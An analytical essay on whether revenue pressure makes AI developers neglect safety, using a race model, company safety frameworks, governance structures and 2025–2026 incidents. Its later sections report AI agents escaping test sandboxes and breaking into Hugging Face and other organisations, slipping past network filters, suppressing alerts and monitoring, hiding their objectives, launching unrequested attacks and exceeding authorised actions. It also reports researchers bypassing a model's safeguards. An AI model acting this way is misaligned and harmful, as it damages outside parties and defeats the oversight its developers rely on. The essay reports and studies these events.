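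Insurers and courts can make a developer pay for harm to other people, insurers by charging careless companies more and courts by awarding damages. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But both remedies work best for moderate harm. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A court can't take more from a company than it owns. Victims bear any loss beyond that, and the developer has no further financial reason to prevent it.

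Wide use also exposes faults that testers missed. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This is a good reason to give a model to a few customers first, while the developer can still fix or withdraw it. But it is weak grounds for shortening testing, because if a model can help with a biological weapon, the first person to find out may be someone who wants to use that help.

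### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition alone would push developers to neglect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

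The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds another team winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The range μ determines how much a team gains by cutting corners on safety. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is small, they are nearly equal in skill, and the most reckless team is likely to win.

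Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, on average, and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. It therefore gains εse/μ.
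- It runs an extra risk, ε, of spoiling a race that it would have won anyway. Since it wins with probability 1/n, this costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 80%, even though no team has become less skilled or more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

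| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, nobody knows any capability** | 50% | 80% |
| **e = 1, each team knows its own** | 67% | 83% |
| **e = 1, everyone knows everyone's** | 67% | 83% |
| **e = 0.5, nobody knows any capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **e = 0.5, each team knows its own** | 56% | 72% |
| **e = 0.5, everyone knows everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case, and two teams that know nothing about capabilities become completely safe when they mind losing half as much. Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has to take risks to stay in the race. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. If it leads by 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because the second team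 could profitably undercut it if it were any more cautious.

#### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues say that a fuller model could include different levels of enmity between teams, vague information about capabilities, or a race that unfolds over time. In their model, the race happens once and has one winner, whereas AI developers release models every few months and the second-best developer still earns billions. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams may need some safety just to build an AI that works in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

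Adding a penalty for causing a disaster shows what courts and insurers might achieve. Suppose the winning team must pay an amount L if it causes a disaster, where success is worth 1. With μ = 1, e = 1 and n teams, each team's safety level becomes 1/n + L/(1 + L), up to a maximum of 1. A penalty worth a quarter of the prize raises safety from 0.5 to 0.7 with two teams, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with five. That is a large improvement for a modest fine, but the fine can be collected only if both the court and the company survive the disaster.

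Later work changes the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the slightest lead wins everything. In its model, a race is usually less dangerous when a small lead is less decisive and when the loser keeps some of the benefits. Public knowledge of capabilities is also often safer than private knowledge. Teams take more risks when they learn they are level, but have less reason to when they learn they are far ahead or far behind.

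Most of the time, the AI market looks more like this second race, since several developers can profit at once. It would look more like the first if developers believed that one of them was about to get permanently ahead, for example by using AI to speed up its own research.

### How safety frameworks respond to rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The developer tests a new model for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or hacking into networks. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer must have the safeguards for that level in place before releasing it.

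OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In its April 2025 revision, the company tracked three kinds of ability, which were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promised not to release one without sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and needed safeguards even during development. An internal group reviewed the evidence and advised OpenAI's leaders, who made the decision.

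That revision also let OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a reckless release elsewhere would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

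This reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing. The reasoning is much less convincing for dangers that come from OpenAI's own model, such as the model escaping its controls or a thief stealing its weights, because a competitor's carelessness does not reduce those dangers. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor's safeguards were comparable to its own, when deciding that they were not would help it sell.

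Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could slide towards disaster as each lowers its safety a little in response to the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to should prevent it from matching the worst competitor. But a third developer with a similar clause could then lower its own standards in response to OpenAI, so the least careful company would still lower everyone's standards.

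#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, by promising to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. The promise was never entirely unconditional. The October 2024 version already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk.

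In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on publishing plans for safety work and regular risk reports, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful research on frontier models.

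Armstrong and colleagues don't consider pledges, but their race model can be used to test this argument. Suppose one team credibly promises the others that it will be completely safe. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the other team has enough of an advantage that it no longer needs to take large risks. Its best safety level is about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. With five teams, the other four still race each other and choose a safety level of about 0.25. The chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%, and the team that made the promise almost never wins.

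Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger in a crowded race than in a race between two developers. By 2026 it faced OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers, which looks more like a crowded race. But in the model, a pledge affects only how the other teams race. A real company that paused might also persuade a legislature to act or prompt customers to ask questions, and Anthropic gave up some of that chance when it dropped the pledge.

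In the model, when every team's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. The condition that replaced the pledge closely resembles this behaviour. If no developer leads for long, as Yeni Şafak reports, Anthropic will rarely be far enough ahead to have to pause. Such a rule gives the least protection in a close race, when the model predicts the most danger.

### Who can overrule the managers

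A safety framework is a company policy that managers can usually rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual corporate structures so that someone other than profit-seeking investors would supervise their managers.

OpenAI started as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn from it, at 100 times their money for the first group. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. An investor in the first group who put in $10 million could still make up to $1 billion, and the cap did not limit how hard investors could push for revenue before they reached it.

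The non-profit's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and used it in November 2023. But it couldn't make employees stay without him, and he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors got ordinary shares, which OpenAI said would make it easier to raise the enormous sums it needed. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors.

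The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop a release, even if OpenAI's framework would allow it. That is the most direct legal power over a release that either company has given to anyone outside its management. This power may be weaker in practice because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

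#### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does more to protect directors who delay a release than to require a delay. Under Delaware law, directors meet it if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

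Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and they need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the price Anthropic set for its shares, 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion, so the listing made it far easier to bring such a case. But a shareholder could use the law to argue for faster releases as well as slower ones, and someone harmed by a model can't use it.

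Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The trust can't forbid a release itself. To stop one, it would have to elect enough directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive.

Through a company they jointly own, Amodei and his six Anthropic co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

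Ordinary shareholders have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. A Los Angeles Times columnist complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that they must trust the founders to do the right thing for humanity. This also means that impatient investors can't vote for quicker releases. But they can still sell their shares. That would leave Anthropic's employees poorer and make it more expensive for the company to raise money, which it will probably need to do again.

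### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus devotes more than 90 pages to risks. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list isn't good evidence that Anthropic is unusually worried. Mowshowitz, who reads the document as a critic, thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business.

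Some admissions are specific, however. Anthropic says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may miss abilities it should have restricted. Its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its measurements of their behaviour may become less reliable. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them. All these risks would grow if Anthropic shortened its testing to keep up with competitors.

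On 2 November Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its scaling policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If so, the extra rules would apply just when slowing down would hurt Anthropic most.

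#### Government customers as a business risk

Anthropic mostly presents its dealings with the US government as a danger to its other business. Nolan reports that the company warned its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also told investors that selling to agencies is risky because the government may change its view of the company or its technology, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

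Investors got a concrete example when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying with the June export controls. Anthropic restored the models after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, but warned that the same thing could happen again. A developer therefore has to consider how officials, as well as customers and competitors, will react to a release. That might make it more careful about dangerous abilities, or simply more anxious to please the administration.

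#### Promises about delay

When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe and will stay under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The prospectus is worded more cautiously. Mowshowitz reads it as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow the overall pace of AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

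Amodei may have been talking about how long Anthropic tests each model. If so, the two promises don't contradict each other, because Anthropic could test every model thoroughly and still build the next one as fast as its competitors build theirs. They would conflict if proper testing took so long that Anthropic fell behind. Anthropic would then have to wait to keep Amodei's promise, although the scaling policy would let it continue because it had lost its lead. The founders have enough votes to wait even if the other shareholders object, but an outsider would have a hard time enforcing Amodei's promise in court.

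## What developers did when safety and revenue conflicted

Developers have made enough decisions between safety and revenue since 2019 to test whether revenue makes them reckless or careful, though the public usually hears about these decisions from the companies themselves. If it makes them reckless, they would delay a model mostly after trouble they can no longer hide, and resume as soon as they can. Careful developers would sometimes give up sales over a danger that nobody outside the company has noticed.

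### Releases before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, so holding back the original no longer achieved much.

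OpenAI waited nine months to release the full version of GPT-2, although nobody had exposed a problem with it. This fits the optimistic view that developers will put safety before revenue without outside pressure. But OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up almost no revenue by waiting. Critics also suspected that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release as a way to get attention.

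In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI launched in April 2025, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient. That is plausible for tests that repeat known questions, but automation helps less when testers are looking for abilities nobody has thought of yet. Nobody has publicly traced a serious accident to the short testing of o3, which could mean that the testing was sufficient or that OpenAI was lucky.

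A few months later OpenAI delayed a model without an incident to prompt it. On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman indefinitely postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, which he had already postponed before, to allow more safety tests. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's report, quotes him explaining that nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, along with a study in which its researchers had retrained it to help with biological and cyber attacks, to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. The company therefore seems to have used the delay for safety tests, as Altman said it would.

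This delay also cost OpenAI little revenue, because people can download an open-weight model for free. The company may have wanted to improve the product as well. On the day Altman announced the second delay, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests.

#### Late safety reports from Google and xAI

Outsiders can rarely tell how long a developer tested a model, but they can see when it publishes the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model and that the release was only "experimental". It published the card about three weeks later, and critics complained that the card left out the results of tests under Google's own safety framework. Google later published those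 results, which showed that the model had come close enough to a dangerous level of hacking skill to set off an internal alert.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. On 20 August xAI published a model card that covered tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In between, on 14 July, xAI received its Pentagon award. Officials may have seen test results in private, but the lack of a public report evidently didn't prevent the sale.

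When a report was late, customers used the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could check the developer's judgement. The model may still have been safe, and the developer may have tested it.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, but only if it publishes them. In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments with this launch. Those commitments had become legally binding in California a month earlier, but the accusation is an advocacy group's claim and not a regulator's finding.

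### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, eight days after it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for its IPO. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to the Mythos Preview model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Anthropic had added classifiers to Fable that block requests for help with hacking.

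Anthropic's preparations suggest that it took care in releasing its best model, although the dates could suggest that it hurried to do so before selling shares. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it doubled the staff working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch, and deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse, and says this "carries real costs".

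Anthropic accepted these costs before any outsider had found a fault in the released model. But it could hardly have sold such a capable model to everyone without strong safeguards, so a company that cared only about revenue might have paid for them too.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered a company to restrict a model.

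Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the researchers' method gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

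The order forced this delay. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release. Its revenue was roughly $125 million a day that quarter, so the suspension put at most about $2.3 billion of sales at risk. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because customers had used Fable for only three days and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

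The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 went back only to a vetted set of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

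MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had also agreed to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, provide staff to work alongside government testers and set aside a large amount of computing power. Anthropic was already doing some of this and presented the rest as its own proposal. Still, a government that can suspend a developer's newest product is in a strong position to get early access without paying for it.

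Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they thought the old safeguards were that strong, the suspension is hard to justify on safety grounds. Outsiders can't read CAISI's evaluation, because earlier in June officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its work.

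The government also delayed OpenAI's next model, this time before the launch. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. We can learn little from either delay about what the developer would have done on its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

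Two days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the company's AI agents began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills in what it thought was a sealed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had not publicly released one of the two. The agents got onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

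In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. No regulator had ordered this. OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale, and at a run rate of about $40 billion a year they would have brought in around $1.5 billion during those two weeks. The pause therefore delayed its next models and may have left some computers idle, but it did not reduce current income.

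By then Hugging Face had made the attack public, and OpenAI had its own reasons, apart from protecting the public, to want secure test environments. California alleges that in another incident, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside the company.

Anthropic had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, but only more than three months after the first one and after OpenAI's case had put every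 developer under scrutiny. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI firms have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Two days earlier, it had named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI has since opened GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, after it found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

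A longer delay might have been very expensive for OpenAI. Reports in mid-August put its annual recurring revenue at just over $40 billion, and in late September unnamed sources told Axios it was close to $70 billion. That rise is suspiciously fast, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. But if they are right and Astra caused half the growth, each month of delay would have cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion in revenue. By restricting only the cyber functions, OpenAI gave up a small part of this revenue and could still sell the model's other functions.

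The restriction is a sensible response to customers who might ask for help with an attack, but it does less to prevent a model from attacking without being asked. The Next Web reported on a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber filters on a pre-release version of Astra. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers get Astra with the filters on, so they should see this much less often. But if OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch, it relied on filters to contain a model that was more likely to make such attacks than the one it replaced.

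OpenAI also has an argument for broad release that doesn't depend on revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the future will be safer if "power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand and recover from AI's disruptions. They compare this with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about a single agency having exclusive access to a powerful model. But governments had decades to learn from car crashes, each of which killed only a few people, while a developer may not get a second chance after a serious enough AI accident. The argument also favours selling as many subscriptions as possible, so it is hard to know how much it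 influences the company's decisions.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1

OpenAI paused training again on about 20 September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The pause also covered evaluations of its most capable models and much of their internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October fits the later date better.

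OpenAI stopped the affected run itself, but it was under pressure at the time. The Associated Press reported in September that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, cut off its frontier training from the internet and then resumed it. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while evading its monitors, but this does not rule out that they found a harder one.

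OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that it had resumed frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on OpenAI's word that the training is now secure.

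On 28 September, while training was still paused, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Profit alone does not easily explain this decision, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a flagship launch that was only weeks away.

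OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, however, and within days it released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. A flagship that exceeded its instructions could also have deleted customers' files or broken into their suppliers' systems, and businesses don't keep paying for a model that does that. The optimistic account predicts that developers will take most care over faults that hurt their own customers, and this was such a fault. The decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would have shelved a model that obeyed its customers perfectly but endangered other people.

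### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The suit concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models, not whether it released one too early.

California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about how safely it tests its models and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also alleges a public nuisance, which in California law is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

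The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. OpenAI can have a good reason for this, because a tester can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But the company then needs secure test environments and close monitoring to compensate. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If managers knew about the signs and carried on, Bonta is probably right about the company's culture. If nobody noticed them, OpenAI was careless, but it would be harder to show that growth was the reason.

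OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which sounds like 80 attacks, but International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Others clearly were not, since the state says OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

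Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. According to the Associated Press, he cited OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company set on hiding its problems would not have published these findings, but the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

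Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Anthropic's breaches support his claim that other developers have the problem too. But they may share it because they all compete to build models quickly, and if so, the fact that it is common would not count against Bonta's explanation.

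The fines the state is seeking would hardly affect OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count far more, such as one for every customer it found OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, but a test earns nothing by itself, so the state would have to show which later sales depended on it. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most.

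No court has ruled on any of these claims. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states that are also pressing OpenAI about the breach. In October, eight states sued the company over a different danger, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Those suits concern a product already on sale, so they bear more directly on whether OpenAI puts revenue before its customers' safety.

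### What independent assessors could see

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers on safety twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, published on 7 July, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, they graded six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. No company got an A in any area.

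*AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, gives the overall grades. Anthropic got the highest, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. The institute also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped "red lines" at which they had promised to stop development. It feared that this would pressure other companies to lower their standards.

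Three of the richest AI businesses got the three best grades in the ranking, which is some evidence that commercial success doesn't make a developer careless. But large companies can afford more staff to write safety policies and answer surveys. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't respond to the institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades whatever they do in private. Mistral said the method doesn't suit developers that publish their models for anyone to download and modify.

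The Future of Life Institute published the grades in its summer index four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic's models had already broken into outside organisations by then, but the company didn't disclose this for another three weeks. The graders therefore gave Anthropic the top mark without knowing about some of its most serious failures, though they could hardly have done better with public documents and a survey. In early December the institute still presented the summer edition as its current index, so the grades don't yet reflect the incidents or the pauses that followed.

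METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal systems and found specific weaknesses that no survey would have revealed. But they needed the company's permission, and nobody has publicly compared all nine developers in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, so it can learn what a model can do but not whether managers overruled someone who wanted to delay a release. Deciding between the two accounts would require evidence about those managers' decisions.

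### Delays before and after exposure

The table shows how long each delay or restriction lasted and what outsiders already knew.

| Decision | Who made it | Duration | What outsiders knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 released in stages, 2019** | OpenAI | Nine months | No misuse known |
| **Open-weight model postponed again, July 2025** | OpenAI | 25 days | No incident known |
| **Fable 5 suspended, June 2026** | US Commerce Department | 19 days | Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards |
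| **Training paused, August 2026** | OpenAI | Two weeks | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |
| **Higher-risk training paused, summer 2026** | Anthropic | Several weeks | OpenAI's attack was public by the time Anthropic disclosed its own breaches |
| **Astra's cyber functions restricted, September 2026** | OpenAI | Still restricted | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| **Training paused, September 2026** | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI had disclosed earlier breakouts |
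| **GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026** | OpenAI | No release by early October | Earlier breakouts, but not this model's fault |

Like OpenAI in its two early cases, Anthropic acted before any public incident when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI gave up little revenue in those cases, and Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos to the whole public anyway. The later decisions seem to have cost developers more revenue, but nearly all of them followed a breakout or an outsider's discovery.

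A delay after an incident is weak evidence of a developer's motives, because even a developer that cares only about profit would probably pause to protect its reputation. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a careful developer would pause after a public break-in 95% of the time and a profit-only developer 80% of the time, someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should be only 54% confident after a pause that the developer is careful. If, with no incident, the careful developer would hold back a valuable model 50% of the time and the profit-only developer 10% of the time, the same person should be 83% confident after seeing that kind of delay. This is why the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care than either of OpenAI's pauses, even though it came after months of bad publicity.

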